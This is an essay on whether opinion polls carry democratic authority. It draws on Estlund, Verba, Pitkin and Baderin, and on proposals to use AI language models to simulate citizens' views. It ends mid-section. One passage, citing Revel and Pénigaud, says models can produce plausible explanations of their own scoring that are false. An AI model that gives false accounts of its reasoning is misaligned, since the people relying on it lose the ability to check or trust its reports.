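# Whether opinion polls carry democratic authority

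## What a poll measures and what democratic authority means

In an opinion poll, a pollster questions a sample of people to estimate what a larger population thinks. George Gallup and a few rivals made the method famous in the 1930s. Gallup argued that without polls, leaders would hear only from letter writers, pressure groups and political henchmen, a remark that Dutwin repeated in a presidential address to the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. Governments and courts now cite polls to justify decisions, and so do AI developers that survey the public about how their models should behave. Citing a poll in this way often implies that a majority has approved the decision, which is a claim to democratic authority. A decision has democratic authority if it binds people because of how they took part in making it, whether or not they think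 it correct. Such authority usually comes from elections and referendums. Whether it can also come from a poll depends on what a poll measures and on what gives a vote its authority.

### How a poll works

The pollster first chooses a population, such as all adults living in the United States, and draws a random sample from it, so that every member has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Each person in the sample gets the same questions in the same words and usually picks from a fixed list of answers. A respondent who prefers an unlisted option can decline to answer but cannot change what the poll is about. An ordinary poll also doesn't give respondents material to study or people to discuss the issues with, while the deliberative poll, a later design, provides both. The pollster then weights the answers so that people from underrepresented groups count for more, and treats the resulting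 percentages as estimates for the whole population.

Random selection works because of the law of large numbers, which Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* explains with a tub of a million red and a million blue marbles. The first ten marbles out of the tub probably won't split evenly, but after several hundred the mix in the hand comes close to the mix in the tub. The margin of error expresses how close. For a simple random sample the formula is:

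margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who give a certain answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for a confidence level of 95 percent. With 1,000 respondents and an even split, the margin is about 3 percentage points. If the pollster could repeat the draw a hundred times, about 95 of the samples would land within that distance of the true figure. The size of the population does not appear in the formula, so 1,000 people serve about as well for a country as for a large city. Adding respondents soon does little to reduce the margin. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers it by only about a point, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). Subgroups have larger margins, and for a group of 200 within the sample the margin is 6.9 points.

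Few real polls are simple random samples. The Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026) lists 5,511 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points, while the formula for a simple random sample would give 1.3. The difference probably comes from weighting and the way Pew selected the sample, both of which can widen the margin. For the 554 Black adults in the survey, the margin is 5.5 points.

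All of these figures measure only the error that comes from chance in drawing a sample. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, collected 2.3 million postcards and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who then won in a landslide. The magazine had written to people richer than the average voter, and Landon's supporters were keener to write back. A bigger sample would have repeated the mistake. Courtney Kennedy (2024), in *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations*, collects evidence that modern polls still miss by more than their stated margins. One study she cites covered over 30,000 polls in 45 countries and found errors considerably larger than sampling alone would produce. Another group of researchers, working from more than 4,000 American state polls, proposed doubling the margin.

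Those studies could measure the errors because an election produces a count to compare the polls with. A poll about whether some practice is wrong has no such check, so the pollster has to assume that the people who answered, once weighted, represent the many who did not. Newport, Shapiro and colleagues (2013) also warn in *Polling and Democracy*, an AAPOR task force report, that results can vary markedly with how a question describes an issue. A poll therefore estimates the share of a population that would choose a given answer to a given question at a given time.

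### Three uses of one result

Suppose a poll of 1,000 adults finds that 62 percent think it is wrong to pay people for donating a kidney. A newspaper could reasonably use the result to report what people think. The margin of error is 3 points, so the true figure is probably between 59 and 65 percent, and even if the margin were doubled, the poll would still show a majority.

Someone else might use the same result as evidence that paying for kidneys is in fact wrong. The best-known argument for trusting majorities in this way is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. It assumes that each member of a group is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and that they judge independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. In *Democratic Authority*, the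 philosopher David Estlund (2007) gives the example of 1,000 people who each have a 51 percent chance of being right. The majority's chance of being right is then about 73 percent, though Estlund calls it almost certain. It takes about 10,000 people to raise that chance to 98 percent.

Estlund's doubts about the theorem go beyond its arithmetic. Many political choices have more than two options, and nobody has shown that people do better than chance on the questions at issue. Where a whole society shares a prejudice, its members can be wrong nearly every time, and then a larger sample makes the majority more likely to be wrong. So a poll may be decent evidence on some moral questions and misleading on others, depending on how people formed their views.

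A health ministry might go further and treat the result as a decision, banning payment because 62 percent think it is wrong and requiring the other 38 percent to comply. This use needs democratic authority, and neither of the other two supplies it. Even if the ministry removed all sampling error by questioning every adult in the country, and so knew exactly what people think, it would still have to explain to the 38 percent why other people's answers to a questionnaire oblige them to comply.

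### Being right and having the right to rule

Estlund's book contains the standard objection to the view that a majority has authority because it is probably correct. He defines authority as the moral power of one agent to require or forbid actions by others through commands, and he argues that knowledge does not confer it. A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to give orders from knowledge of what should be done, and he replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In a 2006 exchange in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he explained that the inference needs a principle that ties expertise to authority and that reasonable citizens could accept even if they doubt that the supposed experts are experts.

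The economist Bryan Caplan was not convinced, and replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability* (2006) that "because I know best" is a far more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us." As a defense of rule by experts, this is open to Estlund's objection, but it also raises a problem for anyone who wants a poll to bind people. If the 62 percent bind the rest because they are right, the ministry has committed the expert/boss fallacy with a crowd as the expert. If they bind the rest because they are more numerous, the ministry needs a principle that ties numbers to authority. Numbers alone do not confer it, since a majority in a crowded train has no right to decide what the other passengers read.

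Criminal trials show that authority is distinct from correctness. Estlund points out that a proper jury verdict binds people within limits even when the jury has made a mistake. If the jury convicts, the jailer must not free the prisoner because he privately believes the prisoner is innocent, and if it acquits, the neighbors must not punish the defendant themselves. The verdict is binding because of the procedure that produced it, which includes evidence, cross-examination and joint deliberation. If a local newspaper polled the town during the trial and found that 80 percent thought the defendant guilty, the town might be right, but the jailer would still have to release the defendant if the jury acquitted.

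### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Power over others is legitimate when it is rightfully held and used. Estlund distinguishes legitimacy from authority. On his account, a state acts legitimately when the process that produced its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, and it has authority when those commands create a duty to obey. The two usually occur together, but some philosophers hold that a state may be entitled to issue commands that citizens have no duty to follow.

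People's belief that power is rightful, usually called "perceived legitimacy," is separate from whether that power is rightful. The confusion between the two goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber used "legitimacy" to mean the belief itself because he wanted to explain why people obey and why some regimes last. For that purpose, it makes no difference whether the belief is true. Polls are a good way to study this belief, since researchers can ask people about it directly, with questions such as "Does the court have the right to decide this?"

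A government that controls the schools and the press can produce a great deal of perceived legitimacy, meaning belief in its right to rule, without having that right. The belief may still have some moral weight, because a state whose subjects accept it can keep the peace with less force, and "realist" political theorists resist a sharp line between perceived and actual legitimacy. David Beetham, for one, held that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is a more demanding test than whether people believe it is legitimate. A survey in which most respondents said that polls ought to settle public questions would show that rule by poll has perceived legitimacy, but not that a poll can bind anyone.

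### The argument against the authority of polls

The case against treating a poll as a decision fits into three lines.

1. A decision has democratic authority only if it comes from a process with authorization, equal standing, public reasoning and accountability.
2. Opinion polls lack these things.
3. Therefore opinion polls lack democratic authority.

Authorization is an act by which people give someone the right to decide, or give a proposal the right to take effect. Equal standing is each member's equal claim, publicly recognized by the society, to a say in a common decision. Public reasoning is the open exchange of reasons through which people form opinions, challenge them and justify them to others. Accountability means that those who decide must answer for the decision, and that others have a way to sanction them or reverse it.

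The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 2 is stronger than necessary, because under premise 1 a process would fail if it lacked even one of the four. But many theorists would reject premise 1 as it stands.

Some theorists base democratic authority mainly on equality. Viehoff (2014), in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues that a citizen ought to obey a law because everyone had an equal say in making it, and disobeying would fail to respect that equality. Christiano, in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, likewise holds that giving each person an equal say publicly realizes their equality, and he derives the limits of democratic authority from the same principle. Within those limits, even a mistaken law is binding. Ten, in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, describes the reasons Christiano gives citizens to obey as content-independent, meaning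 that they come from the way the assembly made the decision and not from the decision's merits.

Estlund replies that a coin toss is fair too. It gives all citizens equal influence over the outcome, since none of them has any, but nobody would accept it in place of an election. He concludes that a democratic procedure must also tend to do better than chance at reaching good decisions, and that people must be able to recognize this from any reasonable point of view. Defenders of equality answer that a coin toss does not treat people as equals the way a vote does. Deliberative democrats instead base legitimacy on public reasoning, and some of them hold that any decision reached through fair discussion is legitimate, whatever its content.

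Instrumental theories reject premise 1 because they judge a process by its results. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that one party normally has authority over others when they would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. On that test, democracy has authority only if it generally leads to good government. Andrei Marmor, who discusses Raz in *Authority, Equality and Democracy*, finds this too narrow and thinks that the fairness of the process matters as well as the soundness of the decision. If Raz is right, though, a government that obeyed the polls could have authority, so long as it governed better that way. This would not be democratic authority in the sense defined above, since the way people took part would matter only as a means, but an instrumentalist will say that this is no loss.

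Because of these disagreements, showing that polls fail one test will not persuade everyone that they lack democratic authority. Someone who cares only about equal standing will want to know whether an equal chance of being selected amounts to an equal say, and has no reason to care that nobody is accountable for a poll's result.

Responsiveness, the degree to which decisions follow the opinions of the people they affect, is not among the four, although many people would put it first. Scott Althaus, a political scientist, argues in *False Starts, Dead Ends, and New Opportunities in Public Opinion Research* that empirical researchers often assume democratic theory is about citizens' policy preferences, which is not the dominant view among theorists. The AAPOR task force does list responsiveness among its democratic ideals, and it endorses Sidney Verba's view that an equal chance of inclusion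 in a poll gives people an equal voice. Yet Newport and colleagues ask only that public opinion have visible influence on decisions, and they deny it "ultimate or exclusive power." Public opinion can have that influence and still be overruled. A minister who takes a poll seriously and then decides the other way is acting within her powers, but she would exceed them if she stayed in office after losing an election.

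## The case for polls as a democratic voice

The men who founded the polling industry in the 1930s hoped polls would do far more than visibly influence ministers. After the 1936 election, Archibald Crossley, one of Gallup's rivals, called polls "the long-sought key to government by the people." Baderin (2013) quotes this phrase in *Political Theory, Public Opinion and Real Politics* to show how early pollsters framed their work in democratic terms. Elmo Roper, another rival, wrote that his purpose was "to set up an America in microcosm," according to *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*.

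Gallup called the opinion poll a "sampling referendum." A referendum puts a question to every voter, which is slow and expensive, so governments hold few of them. A pollster could put the same question to a new sample every week. Gallup and Saul Rae defended the method in their 1940 book *The Pulse of Democracy*, though Bowman notes in *Knowing the Public Mind* that they also thought people would need to evaluate it again in the future. The political scientist Sidney Verba writes in *The Citizen as Respondent* (1996) that even Gallup did not regard the sampling referendum as a way to make laws.

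Polls appealed partly because elections are poor at showing what people think about particular issues. *Quantitative Methods in Politics*, a text from the New Deal years, gives the example of an electorate that supports the President but dislikes some of his policies. A ballot can record the support but not the dislike. The text treats this as a fault in how elections measure opinion, not as a reason to stop choosing officials by election. It also calls a census of opinion less "democratic" than an election, because a census lacks the voluntary aspect of voting.

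Polls also reached people whom nobody had consulted before. A 1940 report on Gallup, which Kreitner (2024) quotes in *The Nation*, described some respondents as "just learning to talk because nobody had previously asked them anything." Kreitner doubts that polls still do this, since ordinary citizens today can hardly complain that they have no chance to speak in public. But some people are much better than others at getting officials to listen, and the best argument for polls rests on this inequality.

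### Equal consideration and unequal voices

Verba made that argument in 1995, in his presidential address to the American Political Science Association. It has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Democracy requires officials to give equal consideration to the needs and preferences of all citizens.
2. Officials can consider only the needs and preferences they know about.
3. They learn about these mainly from citizens who take part in politics, and taking part requires money, time and skill, which some citizens have much more of than others.
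4. A random-sample survey seeks people out whether or not they have these resources.
5. Therefore surveys give officials a less biased picture of the public than political participation does.

Verba's first premise requires officials to have equal information about everyone, not to adopt policies that treat everyone equally. Nobody expects this in a market, where customers with more money have more influence over what shops sell, but one person, one vote is a different ideal. Responsiveness is contested when it means that policy should follow opinion, but the premise covers needs as well as preferences, so someone who thinks representatives should use their own judgment can still accept it. For example, a representative who ignores polls on energy policy still has to know which families can't pay for heating.

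Most of the evidence concerns the third premise. Verba drew it from a large survey of political activity in the United States that he analyzed with Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady. About 90 percent of people with advanced education and professional jobs said that they planned meetings and gave public presentations, compared with around 5 percent of workers with a high school education and lower-status jobs. Academics have these advantages too. In 1995 a congressman tried to end the National Science Foundation's support for the social sciences. Social scientists, who one of his staff said "sure know how to write letters," lobbied hard, and the program survived.

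Some earlier researchers had concluded that it hardly matters who takes part, because voters and nonvoters have similar policy preferences. Verba replies that this finding covers only voting, and only the issues that surveyors chose to ask about. The differences between those who take part and those who don't are larger for other kinds of participation, and larger still when researchers compare economic circumstances and need for government help. But his reply concedes that voters may be fairly representative of the public, in which case polls are a better corrective to letters and campaign donations than to the vote.

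Refusals are a problem for the fourth premise. In the early days of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, fewer than 10 percent of people refused, but by 1995 refusal rates in such surveys had reached 25 to 30 percent. *Poll Power* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2008), by a Pew pollster, reports that Pew's response rate fell from about 36 percent to about 22 percent in the decade before 2008. It adds that people are more likely to answer a survey when its subject interests them, and that weighting only partly corrects for this. So some of the self-selection that random sampling was supposed to remove returns when people decide whether to answer. This self-selection need not favor the rich, however. Verba cites a 1993 study by John Brehm in which the expected shortage of poor and minority respondents did not appear, and two major academic surveys seemed to have too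 few rich people.

### Why people stay silent

Surveys include people who have never written to a representative or joined a protest. Verba argues that how much attention officials owe these people depends on why they were silent. Officials may reasonably pay less attention to those who don't care enough about an issue to act on it, but they fail to give equal consideration if they overlook those who care but lack the means to act.

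Verba uses abortion as his example of activity driven by strong feeling. In his data, twice as many people took the most pro-choice position as the most pro-life one. The pro-choice group was also three times as likely to have a college education and more likely to belong to an organization, so on resources alone it should have dominated the issue. But only 11 percent of its political activity concerned abortion, compared with 58 percent for the pro-life group, which accounted for much more of the activity on the issue, especially the protests. Verba thinks officials can rightly give such a group more attention than its numbers warrant, because strong preferences ought to count for more. A poll then shows officials that the activists do not represent the whole public, but it shouldn't cancel the advantage they get from caring more.

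Verba illustrates silence from lack of means by comparing two benefit programs. Social Security pays its recipients whatever their income. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which Congress abolished in 1996, was a welfare program for poor families. AFDC recipients were more than twice as likely to report serious problems in meeting basic needs for health, housing and food. Yet three times as many Social Security recipients said they had been politically active about their program, and they were eight times as likely to belong to an organization concerned with it. Verba attributes the difference to education and civic skills. The figures don't quite prove this, since AFDC recipients may also have expected less from politics or felt ashamed of the benefit. Verba admits that lack of means is hard to separate from lack of motivation in practice, because people who lack the means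 to act tend to lose the motivation as well.

A survey of welfare recipients can show officials how many of them had trouble paying for necessities, which Verba points out people know better than anyone else does. A national poll on welfare spending would help recipients much less. If one adult in twenty received the benefit, a poll of 1,000 adults would include about 50 recipients, and the other 950 would decide which side had the majority. The wording could also change the result. In a 1992 *New York Times* poll that The Wilson Quarterly describes, 23 percent of respondents favored spending more on "welfare," while nearly two-thirds favored spending more on "assistance to the poor." The AFDC case therefore supports asking poor people about their needs much better than it supports doing what a majority of respondents prefer.

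### Who asks the questions

Verba told his audience, "I am certainly not recommending a government by survey." His main reservation was that surveyors choose the subject for their own purposes, such as attracting readers, helping a candidate or testing an academic theory.

Choosing the subject also costs money. The Wilson Quarterly put the price of a good telephone survey in 2008 at $40 to $50 or more per interview, so a poll of 1,000 people would have cost at least $40,000. Random sampling removes the advantage of wealth in answering polls, but a person with no money still can't commission one. Wealthy campaigns and interest groups can pay for polls when it suits them, choose the questions and publish only the results they like.

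Polls can weaken groups that claim to speak for others. The National Rifle Association could present itself as the voice of gun owners until polls showed that many gun owners disagreed with it on gun control. Other polls found that half of Cuban Americans rejected isolating Cuba, a policy the leading Cuban American lobby supported. Verba claims only that such results gave legislators evidence to use against the lobbies, not that the results defeated them.

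He also warns that respondents often repeat what they have heard from officials and the media, so a government that consults polls may partly be hearing its own messages. Many opinions also do not exist until an interviewer asks for them. He answers the complaint that polls turn leaders into followers by arguing that weak leaders would follow opinion anyway, and that without polls they would follow the opinion of "the better parts of town." He concludes that honest and well-conducted surveys may help to equalize political voice, but he expects greater equality of income and education to do more.

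### The strong claim and the weak claim

People may use this argument to support either a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that a poll majority should decide, as in the example of the ban on paying kidney donors. The weak claim is that officials should weigh poll results and explain any decision that goes against them.

Verba defends only the weak claim, but his comparison of surveys with elections gives supporters of the strong claim their best argument. He notes that good surveys get better turnout than elections, because pollsters seek out participants. Surveys can also be repeated between elections and collect opinions on many issues, while a vote records little more than a choice of candidate. If votes matter because they reveal what people want, a poll that reveals this more accurately should count for at least as much as a vote, and should take precedence when the two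 conflict.

George W. Bush's second term illustrates how little an election can reveal about what voters want. After winning in 2004, he said he had earned political capital and intended to spend it. According to The Wilson Quarterly, most voters did not want the private Social Security accounts he proposed, and seven in ten disapproved of his intervention in the case of Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged woman in Florida who was taken off life support. Polls could show this within weeks, while the next presidential election was years away. The same article suggests that public ignorance of such matters, which opponents of polls might cite against them, would also be a reason not to consult people through elections.

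Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic is a harder case. The proposal lost, although it had received strong support in a research exercise whose participants heard arguments on both sides and had time to reflect. Baderin grants that the research probably gave a more accurate picture of what Australians wanted, perhaps because its participants were more representative than those who voted. By the strong claim, the government should have followed the research rather than the referendum. She finds this undemocratic and expects her readers to agree.

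A supporter of the strong claim can reply that this is only habit, since people are used to counting ballots. Estlund, whose account of authority Baderin draws on, agrees that if democracy's attraction were only that it makes policy track people's attitudes, "highly accurate polls might be as good as votes." He takes this as evidence that democracy must be about something else. But someone who believes that democracy is about tracking attitudes can accept that accurate polls might be as good as votes. To answer them, a critic has to show that a vote does something besides supply information that a poll can't do.

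### How much weight to give a poll

Pollsters have mostly preferred the weak claim. In an address to their professional association, Meyer (1990) complained that journalists overuse a "referendum model" of public opinion whose main virtue is that it is easy to understand. He thought reporters used polls better when they measured the support behind competing interest groups and estimated how much effect each group might have.

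The 2013 AAPOR task force was also cautious. Newport and colleagues wrote that the association may not be in a position to advocate how much, or exactly how, policymakers should use polls. They wanted leaders to know where the public stands, and thought it would be good for leaders either to respond to public opinion when they think it reflects capable judgment or to act against it and explain why. Pollsters have a professional interest in making polls seem important, so their own association's caution is significant. The task force also observed that leaders have historically avoided admitting in public that they follow polls. If so, asking leaders to explain why they act against public opinion would change political practice more than asking them to weigh polls, because many already weigh them in private.

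In 1998, for example, congressional Republicans went ahead with impeaching President Clinton despite strong opposition in the polls. Under the weak claim, they were entitled to do this if they gave the public their reasons. The Wilson Quarterly reports that the party suffered badly in that fall's congressional elections, so the penalty came from voters rather than from the polls.

In *Public Opinion, Political Representation, and Democratic Choice*, Zenz (2015) goes further than the task force and argues that citizens' right to govern themselves gives representatives a duty to respond to public opinion. He argues that representatives should also use their own judgment about the common good, so they have to balance the two. One of his examples is the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Many Democrats in Congress believed that this health care law served the common good, and their party had won in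 2008 after campaigning on similar reforms, but polls showed that most Americans opposed passing it.

A representative can't easily balance her own judgment against public opinion because a typical poll shows which policy people prefer but not by how much. Suppose she estimates the benefits of two health plans at 10 points for plan A and 2 for plan B, while polls show that the public prefers B. She can't combine a score with a ranking. If she turns her own estimate into a ranking too, A comes first by her judgment and B by public opinion, and the ranking she gives more weight will always decide the result, however large the differences in benefit. If public opinion also came in points, she could add the two scores. If the public gave 5 points to A and 6 to B, plan A would win by 15 to 8. If the public gave 5 points to A and 20 to B, plan B would win by 22 to 15.

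According to Zenz, elections, letters and opinion surveys all yield only rankings. He develops a method for getting scores from repeated comparisons between pairs of policies, but he admits that full measurement would probably require more than real surveys can do. An official could reply that she often weighs things without scores, as a judge weighs a defendant's age against the seriousness of the crime. That seems right, but then nobody else can check how much weight she gave the polls, so her explanation matters even more. The missing information also matters for the abortion case, because a poll that counts every answer equally leaves out the strength of feeling that Verba thought officials should take into account.

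Baderin raises a different problem, about what people claim after taking polls into account. She criticizes a practice she calls "democratic restraint," in which political theorists compare their principles with evidence about public opinion, change them where the public disagrees, and then claim that the new version has more democratic legitimacy. For instance, a theorist who thinks that nobody deserves to earn more than anyone else might make room for deserved inequalities because surveys show that people believe in them. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit reason this way in their book *Disadvantage*, arguing that their interviews gave their conclusions more democratic support and so made them, in some sense, more legitimate.

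Baderin argues that including the public's views in a theory makes the theorist's claim more ambitious, although it looks modest. Theorists normally offer an argument that citizens may reject. A theorist who says her theory already includes the public's views claims a special right to be heard, and begins to settle in advance a disagreement that citizens should settle through politics. The objection applies even if she says only that the polls add somewhat to her theory's legitimacy. Baderin prefers theorists to argue for what they believe, and to use opinion research to find out which arguments people can follow.

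Her argument is about theorists and does not directly concern officials, who already have the power to decide. A minister who changes a bill after reading a poll isn't pre-empting anybody. But the minister would make the theorists' mistake by telling parliament that the poll had given the bill a mandate and that members who opposed it were defying the people. The objection does not defeat the weak claim as long as officials treat polls as evidence of what people want and need, and not as part of a bill's authority.

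Baderin leaves some room for opinion research to play a larger role. She takes from Estlund the view that legitimacy depends on honoring what people decide rather than tracking what they prefer, and she sets out three conditions under which research could help with this. The results must feed into decision-making, the participants must know this beforehand and intend their answers to influence the decision, and the questions must closely match the choice that officials will make. A consultation on rebuilding Lower Manhattan after the attacks of September 11, 2001 met the first condition, because its organizers had set up clear links with the decision-makers, who dropped some options after participants strongly opposed them.

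Many opinion polls fail the second condition, since respondents often have little idea why someone wants their views or what will happen to their answers. Some also fail the third. Surveys regularly find significant opposition to inheritance tax, even among people who are unlikely ever to pay it, but respondents tend to view the tax more favorably when asked about it as part of a wider choice about taxes and spending. A government that abolished the tax and cut services to make up the lost revenue could not cite a poll about the tax alone as approval for the cuts, because nobody had asked the respondents about them.

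## Authorization: answering a question and casting a vote

A vote shows officials what people want, and a good poll may show them more. But a vote also changes who has the right to do what. When the winning candidate takes office, she gains the right to sign bills and command the police. The best-known account of this kind of authorization is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967).

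Pitkin distinguished four views of representation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists as formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive. The formalistic view concerns the arrangements that come before representation and start it, and it covers both authorization and accountability. Thomas Hobbes based his whole definition on authorization. As Pitkin (1964) explains in an article on his *Leviathan*, he held that a representative is someone who has been given the right to act by others. The representative uses this right freely, and his acts bind the people who gave it to him. A power of attorney works the same way. If a woman signs one letting her brother sell her house, the sale binds her even if she would have held out for a better price. Merely telling him that she would like to sell doesn't give him the right to sell it.

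Pitkin thought Hobbes's definition was one-sided. Under it, a ruler who ignores his subjects' interests represents them as fully as one who serves them. But the definition does capture how a representative gains the right to act, and polling has no equivalent step. A random sample represents a country in Pitkin's descriptive sense, by resembling it, but that resemblance doesn't give the sample the right to act for the country.

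### Why an answer is not a vote

The argument that respondents authorize nothing has three premises.

1. A vote confers power because a public rule, which voters know beforehand, gives it that effect.
2. A respondent answers a poll under a rule by which the pollster will only report the answer.
3. An act cannot confer a power that no rule attaches to it.
4. Therefore respondents authorize nothing by answering.

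An auction shows why the rule matters. A bidder who raises a paddle at $500 for a vase has to pay if nobody bids more. Someone in the next seat who tells a market researcher that the vase is worth $500 to him owes nothing, even if he wants it more than the bidder does. The auctioneer can't decide afterwards that the researcher's notes count as bids.

The third premise is too strong if "rule" means an existing law. The United States Constitution took effect once nine states had ratified it, although the Articles of Confederation, then in force, required every state legislature to agree. The ratifying conventions therefore conferred a power that existing law did not let them confer. But the delegates knew what their votes would do, because the text before them set the number at nine. So the rule can be any public understanding of what an act will bring about, even one as informal as friends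 agreeing that whoever gets the most nods will choose the restaurant. Respondents to an ordinary poll don't have even an informal understanding like this. Baderin made the same point when she required that participants in opinion research know beforehand that their answers will contribute to a decision.

### A poll that is never wrong

Suppose a polling firm has correctly predicted every vote total in a country's elections for fifty years. A week before the next election, it announces that the challenger will win with 53.2 percent of the vote, and everyone believes it, including the incumbent. To save money, the government proposes to cancel the election and swear in the challenger.

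The government has a good case if elections exist only to find out whom voters prefer, but nobody would have given the challenger her office. Until election day the voters could have chosen someone else, even if none of them was going to. A bank may know for certain that a customer will sign a mortgage on Friday, but it can't register a claim on her house on Thursday. If people later asked the challenger what gave her the right to sign an unpopular law, she could reply only that they would have voted for her.

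The firm's record would also stop being useful, because it comes from predicting votes in elections that took place. If people expected the poll to replace the election, they might think harder about their answers or answer strategically, and there would be no vote count to check the poll against.

In British local elections, if there are no more candidates than seats, the returning officer declares the candidates elected without a vote. They take their seats under a rule set out in law beforehand, even though officials skip the vote because the outcome is certain. Anyone who objects to the candidates can stand against them or find someone who will. No such rule lets officials skip a contested election because a pollster is certain that a popular councillor would beat an opponent.

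Knowing everyone's preferences would not settle who had won, either. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example with seven voters and three candidates.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | B | A |

If the candidate with the most first choices wins, A wins with four. Under another common method, the Borda count, a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. A gets 4 × 2 = 8 points, while B gets 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 9 and wins. A government that knew all seven rankings and then picked a method would be picking the winner. An electoral law prevents this by fixing the method before anyone votes. So a rule known in advance is part of what makes a result the voters' decision, and better information about preferences can't replace it.

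### One voter, and then none

Isaac Asimov's short story "Franchise" (1955) describes a country that has such a rule and no longer holds elections. A computer called Multivac selects a single citizen as the voter of the year, asks him a series of questions, and combines his answers with its vast store of data about the United States to work out who would have won. Revel and Pénigaud trace the idea to Gallup's success in 1936 and to the UNIVAC computer, which forecast Dwight Eisenhower's landslide in 1952.

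Everyone in the story knows beforehand that Multivac's result will settle who governs, so the story has the public rule that the cancelled election lacked. Yet it is hard to say who has authorized the winner. The voter, Norman Muller, answers questions about things like the price of eggs and has no idea how his answers affect the result. He no more chooses a president than a patient chooses a diagnosis by giving a blood sample. The other citizens do nothing. The rule lets a calculation decide who governs, and no citizen does anything in order to confer power on the winner. Authorization therefore requires a public rule, but it also requires people to do something that they know will confer power.

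Some recent research uses AI language models to estimate what people would say. In a 2024 experiment that Revel and Pénigaud describe, Park and colleagues gave a model the transcript of a several-hour interview with each participant. The model reproduced the participants' behavior with a reported accuracy of 85 percent. Models that received only demographic information gave more racially and ideologically biased results. Other researchers use models to predict how each member of a group would rate statements they have never seen, and then use those predictions to choose a statement for the group. Some proposals would simulate whole citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public normally meet to discuss an issue and make recommendations.

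These methods remove the citizen's act to different degrees. Park's participants answered an interviewer's questions, but not the ones the model later answered for them. Someone whom a model simulates from her age, race and income has answered nothing and may not know the simulation exists. She also can't refuse to take part, as she could by hanging up on a pollster, because nobody contacts her. Simulations might become accurate enough to replace pollsters for many purposes, but even one with no errors would have the same defect as the poll that is never wrong.

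### Why Revel and Pénigaud would not let such tools decide

Revel and Pénigaud want language models to help people see where they agree and disagree. They compare the results to a compass, which shows directions without prescribing a route. They also give several reasons why a sophisticated AI process shouldn't replace voting, even though voting gives only an imperfect picture of what people want.

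They argue that political legitimacy depends on informed consent, so the rules for transferring power must be clear to everyone, and everyone must be able to see that others find them clear too. In an election, each person has one vote and decides where it goes. A language model turns people's words into scores by a process that is very hard to inspect, and citizens cannot give informed consent to a procedure they don't understand. Asking the model to explain its scoring would not solve the problem, because models can produce plausible explanations that are false.

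Many voters couldn't explain how their electoral system turns votes into seats, so the argument from interpretability has to depend on whether people could check the rules if they tried. Party observers can watch a count, and anyone who can do arithmetic can repeat the allocation of seats. A language model does badly by that standard, but an ordinary poll might do well if the pollster published the sampling method, the answers and the weights. The argument therefore counts against today's language models more than against polls, and better tools for inspecting models would weaken it.

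Revel and Pénigaud also argue that citizens need equal control over the process and someone who can answer for the result. Nobody could verify that a language model had treated all contributions equally, even if its designers had told it to. The model also can't take moral responsibility for what it produces.

Their other argument doesn't depend on the software making mistakes. People might defer to a machine because they think it knows best, which is Estlund's expert/boss fallacy with software as the expert. Revel and Pénigaud reply that legitimate power depends on conditional authorization among rough equals. Voters give power to someone whose judgment they can dispute, and they can take that power back. If people came to regard a machine as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to dispute its judgment, and the authorization would become unconditional in practice. Whether this would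 happen is an empirical question, and people often argue with experts.

For similar reasons, Revel and Pénigaud worry more about a claim to match the popular will perfectly than about an acknowledged gap between the people and their representatives. A government that claims to do exactly what the people want can tell its opponents that they are resisting their own will. An elected government cannot say this as easily, because the vote count shows how many people voted against it.

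### People who did not vote or knew little

Elections also bind people who authorized nobody, since those who stay home on election day must still obey the laws that the new parliament passes. Respondents' failure to authorize anything therefore does not seem to be a weakness unique to polls.

A person who stays home on election day has the power to vote, and she can know from the electoral law that others will make the choice if she doesn't use it. A shareholder who skips the annual meeting is in the same position. People missing from a poll are in a different position because nobody offered them a part in it that they could decline.

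This reply works less well for people who voted for the losing side, since they used their power to try to give the office to someone else. Hobbes answered that anyone who joins an assembly agrees to accept what its majority decides, but most citizens were born in their country and never chose to join it. A more plausible view is that the electorate as a whole authorizes the winner, under a rule that gives each member an equal part. Why that rule should bind the losers is then a question about equality, which authorization alone can't answer. It would be wrong to claim that each citizen has personally authorized an elected government.

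The objection that many voters are ignorant is easier to answer, because authorization requires people to know what their act will do, not to be well informed about the subject. Many voters know little about the candidates, while a poll respondent who has donated a kidney may know a great deal about donation. But even an uninformed voter knows that marking a ballot helps put someone in office. Similarly, a tenant who signs a lease without reading it has still rented the apartment, while a housing expert who praises the apartment in a survey has not.

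### A law that makes a poll binding

If polls lack authority only because no rule gives them any, a legislature could pass such a rule. Suppose a parliament passes a law that will ban payment for kidneys if a poll in May shows majority support. Whether the respondents would authorize the ban depends on how the law works.

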